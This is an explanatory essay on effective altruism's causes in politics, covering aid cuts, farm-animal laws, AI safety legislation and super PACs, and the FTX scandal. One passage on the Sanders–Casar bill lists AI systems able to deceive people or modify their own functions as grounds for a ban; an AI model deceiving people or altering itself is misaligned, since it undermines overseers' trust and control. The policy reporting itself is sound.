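| Bednets and vitamins from charities | Donors | Almost nobody | Almost none |
| Government health aid | Congress and the president | Taxpayers | "America First" Republicans |
| Cage-free pledges | Food companies | Egg producers | Few |
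| Legal limits on cages and crates | Voters, state legislatures | Egg and pork producers | Farm-state Republicans |
| Meat grown from cells | Companies, food regulators | Ranchers | Mostly Republican state governments |
| Research on AI safety | Donors, researchers, AI companies | Almost nobody | Almost none |
| Laws on AI safety | Congress, state legislatures | AI companies and their investors | The Trump administration, and some Democrats |

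### Foreign aid

Before 2025 the US government spent about $12 billion a year on global health, roughly 28 times what GiveWell directed in its 2025 financial year. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump froze foreign development aid for 90 days. Officials working with Elon Musk then dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had run most of the country's aid programmes. In March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the administration was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes.

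Effective altruist funders could rescue only a small part of this. GiveWell reviewed interrupted programmes and paid for some that met its usual standard. The Life You Can Save and Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, opened a joint Rapid Response Fund. Coefficient Giving has since committed $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2027 and 2028. That is a large sum for a private funder, but it equals about 15% of the former US global health budget in each of those years.

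Filling the gaps also risks reducing the pressure on a government to restore the best programmes, since donors would have taken them over. GiveWell would struggle to estimate how its grants affect Congress's funding decisions, even though it can estimate how many deaths a net prevents.

#### Fellow citizens first

The conservative argument for the cuts starts from loyalty to those closest to you. In a television interview in January 2025, Vice President JD Vance described a Christian duty to love your family first, then your neighbours, community and fellow citizens, and then the rest of the world. He was defending the administration's immigration policy, but the same ordering applies to aid. Pope Francis disagreed in a letter to American bishops, writing that Christian love doesn't spread outwards in this way and pointing to the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helps a stranger.

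Another conservative argument is that a government collects taxes by force and acts on behalf of its citizens, so it shouldn't be generous with their money. This argument doesn't apply to private giving. Someone who accepts it can welcome the closure of USAID and still give a tenth of their salary to the Against Malaria Foundation.

Critics also complained that much aid was wasteful or promoted progressive causes. Many effective altruists would partly agree about the waste, since GiveWell was founded on the view that most charities can't show that they work. Dean Karlan spent more than two years as USAID's chief economist trying to steer its money towards programmes with better evidence. He resigned in February 2025 as the administration dismantled the agency.

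A government can put its own citizens first and still have good reason to spend money on foreigners. When the US Department of Transportation judges safety rules, it values preventing one American death at about $13 million. GiveWell estimates that bednets save a life for every $5,500 spent. A government could therefore value a foreigner's life at one two-thousandth of a citizen's and still find bednets worth buying. Most aid is much less effective than bednets, so this doesn't justify USAID's whole budget. But people who differ widely in how much they favour their own country could still agree to fund the best programmes.

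#### The Republican HIV programme

Republicans and Democrats agreed for a long time on PEPFAR, the American programme that pays for HIV treatment and prevention abroad. President George W. Bush proposed it in 2003, evangelical leaders campaigned for it, and the House of Representatives approved it by 375 votes to 41. The State Department credits it with saving about 25 million lives. Many of its religious supporters backed it because it could treat sick people, and had no interest in calculating cost per life. They persuaded Congress to provide money that a more careful comparison of health programmes might never have raised.

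The consensus broke down over abortion. In 2023 some anti-abortion groups and House Republicans objected that PEPFAR's money reached organisations that promoted abortion, which the programme's defenders denied. Congress eventually renewed PEPFAR for one year instead of the usual five.

Republicans then split over the cuts. In 2025 the White House asked Congress to take back $9.4 billion it had already approved, mostly for foreign aid, including $400 million for PEPFAR. Senate Republicans removed the cut to PEPFAR and passed most of the rest without any Democratic votes. That September the administration published an "America First" strategy for global health. Clinics still handed out the same HIV drugs, but the strategy justified the remaining programmes by their benefits to Americans, such as stopping outbreaks before they reach the United States.

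Britain's main parties have also changed their positions on aid. Britain first met the target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid in 2013, under a Conservative-led government. A later Conservative government lowered the figure to 0.5% in 2021, and in February 2025 the Labour prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a further cut to 0.3% to pay for defence. Someone who supported the 0.7% target throughout would therefore have agreed with each party at some times and disagreed with it at others.

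### Farm animals

Cage-free campaigns avoid legislatures, since a company can impose its pledge on suppliers without a vote. But companies can break their pledges, and a pledge by McDonald's doesn't bind supermarkets, so animal advocates have sought laws as well.

The most important is California's Proposition 12, which about 63% of the state's voters approved in 2018. It sets minimum space for laying hens, breeding pigs and calves raised for veal. A breeding pig, for example, must have at least 24 square feet. The law applies to eggs, pork and veal sold in California, wherever the animals were raised. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, but the state produces hardly any, so most of the burden falls on farmers elsewhere.

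Iowa has about seven pigs for every person, and its politicians objected that Californians were writing Iowa's farm rules. The pork industry challenged California's law in the Supreme Court and lost 5–4 in 2023. The vote crossed party lines, with three Republican appointees and two Democratic appointees upholding the law, and three Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee voting to let the challenge continue.

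The industry's allies then turned to Congress. In 2023, Republicans from Kansas and Iowa introduced the EATS Act, which would have stopped states from setting standards for farm products from other states. House Republicans put a narrower version in their 2024 farm bill and introduced another in 2025 as the Save Our Bacon Act. The Trump administration also sued California in July 2025, blaming the state's rules for high egg prices.

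Some Republicans opposed these efforts, including Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida congresswoman on the right of the party. They could appeal to states' rights and to a Chinese company's control of Smithfield, the largest American pork producer. Farmers who had already paid to convert their barns also stood to lose, because an override would have let cheaper pork back into the California market.

#### Bans on cultivated meat

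Cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells, was supposed to avoid these fights by letting people eat meat without raising animals. Effective altruist funders have supported work on it for years. It went on sale in the United States in 2023, in tiny quantities, and Florida and Alabama banned it the following year. By the end of 2025, Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska had also banned it, and Indiana and Texas had passed temporary bans.

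Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, presented the state's ban on cultivated meat as a defence of ranchers against a "global elite" that wanted to make people eat meat from a petri dish. Cultivated meat was far too scarce at the time to threaten any rancher's income, so the bans probably owed more to what it symbolised than to any competition it then posed.

Again, the split was not strictly along party lines. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, said he agreed with DeSantis. A libertarian law firm, the Institute for Justice, represented the company that challenged Florida's ban, and some Nebraska ranchers opposed their state's ban because they didn't want protection from a competitor.

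#### Conservatives for animals, and critics on the left

Concern for animals extends beyond the left. Matthew Scully, who wrote speeches for George W. Bush, published *Dominion* in 2002, a religious and conservative case against factory farming. In 2018, Floridians voted to ban commercial greyhound racing with 69% of the vote, on the same day they first elected Ron DeSantis, a Republican, as governor. The White Coat Waste Project attacks government experiments on dogs and cats as a misuse of taxpayers' money, an argument that appeals to people who wouldn't join an animal rights march.

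Left-leaning voters also reject some animal welfare measures. In 2024, about 64% of voters in Denver, a heavily Democratic city, rejected a ban on slaughterhouses. In Sonoma County, California, about 85% voted against closing large farms. Voters in both parties seem to accept rules against obvious cruelty much more readily than measures that would end an industry, and most still buy meat.

Some of the sharpest criticism of effective altruism's work on animals comes from the left. In the essay collection *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023), edited by Carol Adams, Alice Crary and Lori Gruen, several contributors argue that the movement's funders favour work whose results they can count. They say funders reward large groups that win cage-free pledges and neglect sanctuaries, local activists and vegan projects in Black communities. They also object that this approach leaves the economic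 system behind factory farming in place.

Effective altruists can answer that a revolution that may never come does nothing for hens in cages today, and that sanctuaries house very few of the billions of animals on farms. This is a good argument for choosing cage-free campaigns over sanctuaries. It is weaker against the claim that better-funded grassroots groups could change how people think about animals, because nobody has measured that effect well. Cage-free campaigns may be disliked both by a vegan socialist who thinks they demand too little and by an Iowa pork producer who thinks they demand too much.

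### How AI safety reached the legislature

Until about 2023, people working on AI safety mostly needed donors and researchers, and their papers on alignment didn't threaten anyone's business. Some of the early donors were libertarians, including Peter Thiel, who gave money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As late as 2022, libertarians were the largest political group in the LessWrong survey.

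Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced the AI safety bill SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version would have applied to companies that spent more than $100 million training a model. They would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a company whose failures led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

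The bill divided both Democrats and the technology industry. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democratic members of Congress from California. Elon Musk, who was then campaigning for Trump, supported it, as did the Hollywood actors' union. After some amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill with mostly Democratic votes, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it.

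A year later, Republicans argued among themselves over AI regulation. The Senate was considering a proposal, favored by technology investors, to stop states from regulating AI for several years. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the move to delete it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so in July 2025. That December, Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order.

A researcher who has worried about human extinction since 2013 could have kept the same opinions while their allies changed. Those allies would have included a libertarian billionaire in 2013, a San Francisco Democrat in 2024 and a Tennessee conservative in 2025. The EA Survey is consistent with this up to 2024, since the movement's left-leaning majority stayed roughly the same size while the politics of AI changed.

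### Super PACs for and against regulation

Companies and their executives soon began spending heavily on elections, mainly through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on a race but can't coordinate with the candidate. The first large AI network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors.

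A rival network, Public First, followed within months and wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats, so the money doesn't divide neatly by party.

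Their biggest battle was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries.

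Bores came second, even though Public First had outspent its rival by almost two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The result is therefore little evidence of what Democratic voters think of regulation. It may be better evidence that an extra few million dollars makes little difference in an expensive race.

Both networks became more cautious after that. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expense in a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", and Graham lost in November.

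AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats across the cycle. Together with the cryptocurrency industry, they spent about $250 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows why their claims of success mean little. The main cryptocurrency network boasted of winning about 92% of its races, but it had funded dozens of candidates who were almost certain to win. It won ten of its 18 competitive races.

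The general election also went badly for Republicans everywhere. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races lost, and many of them would probably have lost even if AI companies had not been involved.

### Sanders, Bannon and the divided right

The most ambitious AI bill so far came from the left wing of Congress. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. The bill covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Some violations could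 lead to 20 years in prison.

The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing such systems and get approval before releasing them. The ban would extend to systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

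The bill drew some unexpected support. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted something "more measured". Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

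A week before the bill appeared, Sanders had shared a stage in Washington with Steve Bannon, the nationalist who once advised Trump in the White House. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit long concerned with existential risk, organised the event, called the Pro-Human Assembly. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) describes the institute's 33 principles, which include keeping humans in charge of AI.

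National conservatives such as Bannon can oppose AI without accepting longtermism. Bannon's complaint was about power, and he told the audience that American citizens would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Sanders makes a similar complaint about billionaires. The two disagree about China, as Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. Sanders wants a treaty with Beijing to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology entirely.

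President Trump, a Republican, rejects both versions of restraint. He told the United Nations that month that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and described superintelligence as a race America was winning. Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, reports that AI is dividing the right. Conservatives who worry that machines will take jobs and weaken families now have to choose between acting on that worry and supporting their party's leader.

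### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, has made the best-known argument against AI safety laws. He says they amount to "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Sacks was responding to a plan that Amodei published on 30 November 2026. Amodei wanted Congress to consider compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside AI companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Under the plan, the government could also block the training or release of a model.

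*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks calls these "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". For example, if audits and evaluators cost $10 million a year, a company with sales of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with sales of $10 million would spend all of it. The large company might benefit overall, because it would face fewer competitors.

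The strength of this objection depends on whom the law covers. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so a start-up with $10 million in sales would have been far below that threshold. Sacks worries about the many small custom models that businesses are adopting, and a threshold could exempt most of them.

But thresholds have critics too. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, one reason he gave was that it did not cover smaller models, which might prove just as dangerous. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates share this concern, especially about models that anyone can download and modify. Extending a law to small developers would address Newsom's objection but invite Sacks's.

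Suspicion of the companies' motives is reasonable in any case, because they would help to write the rules and have better access to Congress than their smaller rivals. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is necessary, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Sacks shares Noah's distrust of the companies but draws the opposite conclusion about regulation.

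Capture alone doesn't explain the companies' behaviour, though. On the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass humans. Brockman is also one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation. Either he sees no conflict between national limits on superintelligence and eliminating state laws, or OpenAI hasn't settled on a position.

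Sacks prefers to make developers responsible for their products. He would let people sue over defective products instead of requiring government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

Liability has the advantage that officials don't have to predict which models will cause harm. It works well when a faulty chatbot gives a business bad advice, but badly for the disasters that AI safety advocates fear most. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue, and a company can't pay for damage worth more than everything it owns.

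### What voters think

The public is more worried about AI than the leaders of either party would suggest. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports these results:

| View | Share |
|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (all adults) | 64% |
| AI is developing too fast (Democrats) | 76% |
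| AI is developing too fast (Republicans) | 54% |
| AI is developing too slowly (all adults) | 8% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI | 31% |
| Trust Democrats more on AI | 23% |
| Trust Republicans more on AI | 21% |
| Trust neither party on AI | 39% |

The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for each party, but not nearly large enough to explain a gap of 22 points. Democrats are more worried about the pace of AI than Republicans are. Although the Republican president talks about winning the AI race, a small majority of Republicans also thinks AI is moving too fast.

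About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Democrats and Republicans answered similarly. But Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats put more on the environment, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

These answers don't show that people support the Sanders and Casar bill. The published results include no question about a ban on superintelligence, and people may favour human control in general but oppose a ban once they hear its drawbacks. People can also mean different things by "too fast". A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also mentioned *The Terminator*.

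The poll suggests that neither party has an advantage on the issue yet. The two-point difference in trust between the parties is well within the margin of error, and the largest group trusts neither. Voters often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they already like, so their similar answers on human control could diverge if party leaders keep taking sides.

### Should AI safety groups stay nonpartisan?

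The essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that AI safety advocates should work hard to keep AI safety from becoming a party issue. It compares them to an astronomer who discovers that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth and keeps posting about zoning between television appearances. Even if she is right about zoning, people will wonder how worried she really is about the asteroid, and those who disagree with her about zoning will trust her warnings less.

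People who want new laws and treaties can't avoid politics altogether, so the essay distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, such as licensing AI models or controlling chips, from "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration, feminism or the Middle East. It recommends that safety organisations take no position on hobby politics, that people in prominent roles keep such opinions to themselves, and that the field deliberately seek champions in both parties.

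The essay uses climate change as a warning. The issue became partisan in the United States even though campaigners appealed to a universal concern, the future of everyone's children. The essay gives two main reasons. Carbon taxes and drilling limits threatened industries that had the money to spend decades portraying climate action as a left-wing project. The proposed solutions also involved more regulation and international cooperation, which the left already wanted. Activists then deepened the divide by taking up other left-wing causes, which confirmed sceptical Republicans' suspicions.

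AI safety has both of the underlying problems. AI companies and investors have plenty of money to spend, and Trump, by using the phrase "globalist scheme", has already presented international limits on AI as foreign to conservatives. The comparison with climate change doesn't show how much the activists' other opinions mattered. If fossil fuel companies would have made climate change partisan anyway, activists would have gained little by being more disciplined. One commenter also points out that climate action is less clearly a partisan issue in Britain, where supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK are split almost evenly on it.

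Some readers object that AI safety has lost more by keeping its distance from the left than it would by joining it. One argues that a movement with the left's suspicion of profit would have been less willing to send its members to work at AI companies, where they ended up helping to build the technology. Another participant replies that much of the left regards AI as a scam that doesn't work, which makes it an odd ally for people who think AI could kill everyone. This participant acknowledges Bernie Sanders as an exception and also names Republicans who have shown concern about AI, such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn.

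Both sides have a point, and which is stronger depends on the law in question. The coalition that beat the ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to one included people who agreed on almost nothing else. A group that first demanded agreement on immigration or climate change could not have assembled it. Organising mass protests against AI companies, however, may require help from left-wing unions and activists, who will expect some support in return.

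Silence can also make people less candid. One commenter notes that many people in AI safety think the field's problem and society's other problems share a cause, a failure to coordinate. They can't fully explain why they fear an AI race without mentioning those other problems. An opponent could also find out in minutes that hardly any of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed were conservatives, and that Coefficient Giving openly funds both AI safety and campaigns for hens. The opponent would make more of this if the researchers seemed to be hiding it.

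It is probably better to answer honestly when asked about unrelated subjects, but not to campaign on them in the organisation's name. This gives up little, and a conservative donor or senator has less reason to withdraw support. But it doesn't resolve disagreements over AI itself. An advocate who has never mentioned zoning still has to decide whether to ask for Sanders's treaty with China or Bannon's embargo, and either choice will lose one man's support.

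## How each camp affects the other's reputation

Few outsiders know all of effective altruism's causes. They usually hear about one, learn that its supporters are called effective altruists, and judge the other causes by that one. The summary at the top of Gold's *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) describes effective altruists as people focused on reducing harm from AI. A reader who thinks fears about AI are hysterical may trust a malaria charity a little less after learning that effective altruists recommend it.

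This can happen only if people know that both camps belong to the same movement. Someone who gives to the Against Malaria Foundation because a friend suggested it, and has never heard of effective altruism, can't hold AI safety against the charity. The damage is therefore likely to be greatest among people who follow the movement closely, such as journalists, congressional staff and students thinking of joining.

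Animal welfare work can also hurt AI safety's reputation. In autumn 2026, a memo that circulated in the White House accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families". Some of them do fund shrimp welfare, mostly by giving farms electrical equipment that stuns shrimp before slaughter. Shrimp welfare has nothing to do with AI, but mentioning it was an easy way to make people who warn about AI look ridiculous.

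### Does global health help AI safety?

When critics attack effective altruism over AI, its defenders tend to cite its work against malaria. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026) includes Peter Singer's reply to the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Singer points out that donors have used GiveWell's research to direct $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. That is about $4,100 per life, in line with GiveWell's current estimates for its top charities.

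Olvera replies similarly, with a list that includes a malaria vaccine trial and bans on the pesticides that people most often use to kill themselves. The list gives effective altruism a little too much credit in places. Olvera mentions that such bans cut suicides in Sri Lanka by about 70%, but Sri Lanka introduced most of them before the movement existed.

A good record on malaria gives people some reason to listen to effective altruists on other subjects. It suggests that they care about strangers and will change their minds when a charity turns out not to work. It is much less relevant to whether they can forecast what AI will do, since GiveWell earned its reputation by reading trials carefully. Many of the people working on AI are also different, so a malaria researcher's good judgement is weak evidence of an alignment researcher's.

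Within the movement, global health seems to have led people to AI safety. Over half of those who had changed causes by 2019 started with global poverty, and the long-term future gained the most people from these moves. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the movement's New York conference in October 2026, told AFP that the focus on AI had at first been "a little bit off-putting", but now thinks this reaction was totally wrong, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

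It is less clear that outsiders who approve of the movement's global health work come to approve of its AI safety work. The socialist magazine *Jacobin*, for example, accepts that the Against Malaria Foundation is a better use of money than many other charities, but then cites it as evidence of how far the movement has strayed by funding AI safety. In this argument, bednets make AI safety look worse because the money spent on an AI conference could have bought nets instead.

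To help settle the question, researchers could describe effective altruism to one group as a movement that buys bednets and works on AI safety, and to another as one that works only on AI safety. If the first group trusted the AI work more, the link to global health would be making it more credible. A third group, told only about the bednets, would show whether mentioning AI reduces support for global health.

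### Bankman-Fried and FTX

The movement's worst scandal involved Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor who mostly favoured the long-term camp. He was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2012 when MacAskill, over lunch, encouraged him to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Bankman-Fried became a trader, worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2017, and then started the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research. He founded the exchange FTX in 2019 and was worth $26 billion at his peak, according to Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?*.

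In early 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the Future Fund, with MacAskill as an adviser. By September it had committed about $160 million, mainly to work on AI, pandemics and other long-term concerns. But FTX had been secretly passing its customers' deposits to Alameda. When customers rushed to withdraw their money that November, about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

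Effective altruists disagree about how much of this was the movement's fault. In March 2023 *Time* reported that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned MacAskill and other leaders about his conduct years earlier. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures, then the parent organisation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, later found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. Both accounts can be true, since the warnings could have given leaders reason to distrust Bankman-Fried without revealing the fraud.

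Bankman-Fried's reasoning also looked uncomfortably similar to that of effective altruists. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing, with some caveats, to keep taking it. The expected value rises with every round, but the chance of surviving ten rounds is only about one in 840. Most effective altruists don't go that far, and only 37% endorsed being roughly risk-neutral in that year's EA Survey.

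#### Money for both parties

Bankman-Fried gave about $40 million to political campaigns and groups in the 2022 election cycle, nearly all of it on the Democratic side. Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, gave about $24 million to Republicans. After FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried told an interviewer that he had donated about the same amount to each party but had kept the Republican donations secret because he expected reporters to object. Prosecutors said he had used customers' money for more than $100 million in political donations, some of them made in colleagues' names.

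Many Republicans called Sam Bankman-Fried a Democratic megadonor because his publicly disclosed donations went to Democrats. It is hard to say how much of his giving was altruistic. He wanted the government to prepare for pandemics, but he also wanted cryptocurrency rules that suited FTX, and a friendly member of Congress could help with both.

#### Carrick Flynn's campaign

Sam Bankman-Fried's money most clearly hurt a cause in the 2022 Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon, six months before his fraud emerged. Carrick Flynn, who had researched AI policy at Oxford and Georgetown, ran in the primary and made preventing pandemics central to his campaign. Many effective altruists donated, and some travelled to Oregon to knock on doors.

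Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded mainly by Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million supporting Flynn. House Majority PAC, which normally helps Democrats beat Republicans, spent about another $1 million on him after receiving a large donation from Bankman-Fried. The other Democrats in the race jointly condemned House Majority PAC's spending. Flynn said he had never met Bankman-Fried, but he faced questions until the end of the campaign about why a cryptocurrency billionaire in the Bahamas cared so much about an Oregon primary.

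Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with about 37% of the vote. Flynn came second with 18%, or about 13,000 votes, so Protect Our Future spent around $800 per vote. Flynn was a first-time candidate and might have lost anyway. Still, the campaign introduced many Democratic politicians to effective altruism as an outside group with too much money, and most of them had no reason to know about the movement's work on malaria.

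### What the public noticed

Most Americans didn't connect FTX with effective altruism because they had never heard of the movement. Awareness is easy to mismeasure in a poll. YouGov polled 1,000 Americans in 2023 and reported that 22% were familiar with effective altruism, but Rethink Priorities called that figure "exceptionally unlikely to be true" in *are 1 in 5 americans familiar with ea*.

People often claim to know a term because they recognise the words in it. In 2025, 12% of American adults said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said the same of "globally neutral advocacy", a term Rethink Priorities had made up. Rethink Priorities therefore asks people to explain what effective altruism means and judges their answers by two standards. Under the strict standard, it counts only clear references to the movement's ideas or leading figures. Under the looser one, it also counts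 vaguer answers that seem roughly right.

| Survey date | Say they have heard of it | Pass the looser check | Pass the strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 12% | 2% | Under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |

*How many people have heard of effective altruism* describes the first survey, which had 6,130 respondents and took place seven months before FTX collapsed. The 2024 survey had 4,890 respondents, according to Rethink Priorities, and the 2025 survey had about 5,600. The decline in measured awareness may partly reflect stricter marking of people's explanations. But if the scandal had made effective altruism famous, awareness should have risen.

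In 2025, 20% of adults said they had heard of Bankman-Fried and 16% had heard of FTX, compared with 6% for GiveWell and 1–2% for MacAskill. About as many said they had heard of a name that Rethink Priorities had invented as had heard of MacAskill. Most people who know about the fraud therefore don't know of its connection to bednet charities.

#### Opinions among the few who know

People who know about effective altruism mostly like it. In *Pulse 2024*, 51% of those who passed the strict check were positive and 38% negative, compared with 70% and 22% of those who passed the looser check. By early 2025, 65–70% were positive and 20–28% negative, depending on the check.

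These percentages are very rough. The 51% is based on fewer than 49 people (under 1% of 4,890), so its margin of error is at least 14 points. The apparent improvement between 2024 and 2025 could easily be chance.

FTX seems to have lowered opinions of effective altruism among people who had heard of both. In 2025, those who passed the strict check and knew about FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who didn't. The gap was about the same with the looser check. FTX may not account for the whole gap, because people who follow financial scandals may also read more criticism of the movement or be more suspicious of billionaires to begin with.

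Students took little notice of FTX's collapse. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 1,200 of them between November 2022 and February 2023, when the story was in the news almost daily. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) reports that of the 233 who had encountered effective altruism, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it meant or where they had heard of it. A reader objected that some of the others might have thought less of the movement because of FTX without mentioning it. Asking directly whether they had any concerns would have been a better test.

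Surveys of the public also provide little information about small but important groups. The same article includes reports that people who worked in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. One commenter suspected that AI researchers and academics at top universities, who were far more likely to know about the movement, had also become much more negative about it. If so, the scandal may have done the most damage among the people the long-term camp most needed to persuade.

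### Damage inside the movement

Effective altruists reacted much more strongly than the public. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities asked members to rate their satisfaction with the movement on a ten-point scale. Among 951 people with ratings from before and after the collapse, 43% had become less satisfied, 53% hadn't changed and 4% had become more satisfied. Two-thirds of those who became less satisfied lowered their rating by only one point. But over 30% of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leadership, and 38% said they were less likely to associate with the movement.

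Their behaviour changed too. The movement's newsletter was gaining about 290 subscribers a month before the collapse and losing about 150 a month by 2023. New pledges to Giving What We Can were about 70% lower in 2023 than in 2022. The number of people donating through EA Funds, which raises money for causes in both camps, had fallen by about a fifth by September 2023.

The fall in pledges probably hurt global health more than any survey result suggests, because many people who pledge a tenth of their income give it to malaria and other poverty charities. These charities had done nothing wrong. The fall is the best evidence that a scandal connected mainly with one camp reduced support for the other.

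Other things changed besides reputation. The FTX money that had paid for outreach was gone, and Giving What We Can paused its campaigns at what is normally the best time of year for donations. Publicity for MacAskill's book had also made 2022 an unusually good year, and inflation left people with less to give. The timing makes it hard to believe that FTX had little effect, but nobody has separated the effect of embarrassment from that of the lack of advertising.

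The FTX scandal seems to have done less harm to charities that raised money for a single cause. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* includes a guess, based on conversations with fundraisers, that the scandal hardly affected these charities and hurt community-building groups somewhat more. GiveWell later raised more money in its 2025 financial year than in any previous year, which fits this guess. Donors who want to buy bednets can give through GiveWell without engaging with the wider movement.

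### Criticism from the left

Left-wing critics mostly object to the movement's closeness to rich donors and technology companies. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified their wealth and power. This describes Bankman-Fried fairly well, but it fits less well with the thousands of ordinary earners who have pledged a tenth of their income. Even combined, though, their donations give them much less influence than a single billionaire has.

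Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, made an influential version of the argument in *Wired* in November 2022. She wrote that effective altruists' money had helped create the race to build ever more powerful AI, and that their talk of a distant catastrophe drew attention away from harm AI was already doing, such as exploiting workers and treating minorities unfairly.

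There is good evidence for the first half of this claim. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and *Time* found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early employees and funders. Effective altruists can reply that other companies would have built the same technology with less interest in safety. They may be right, but people who regretted helping to start a race would also say this.

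The second half of the argument is weaker. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risks from AI made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. The experiments tested ordinary people, though, while Gebru was also concerned about researchers and funders, and a grant for alignment research does leave less money for other work.

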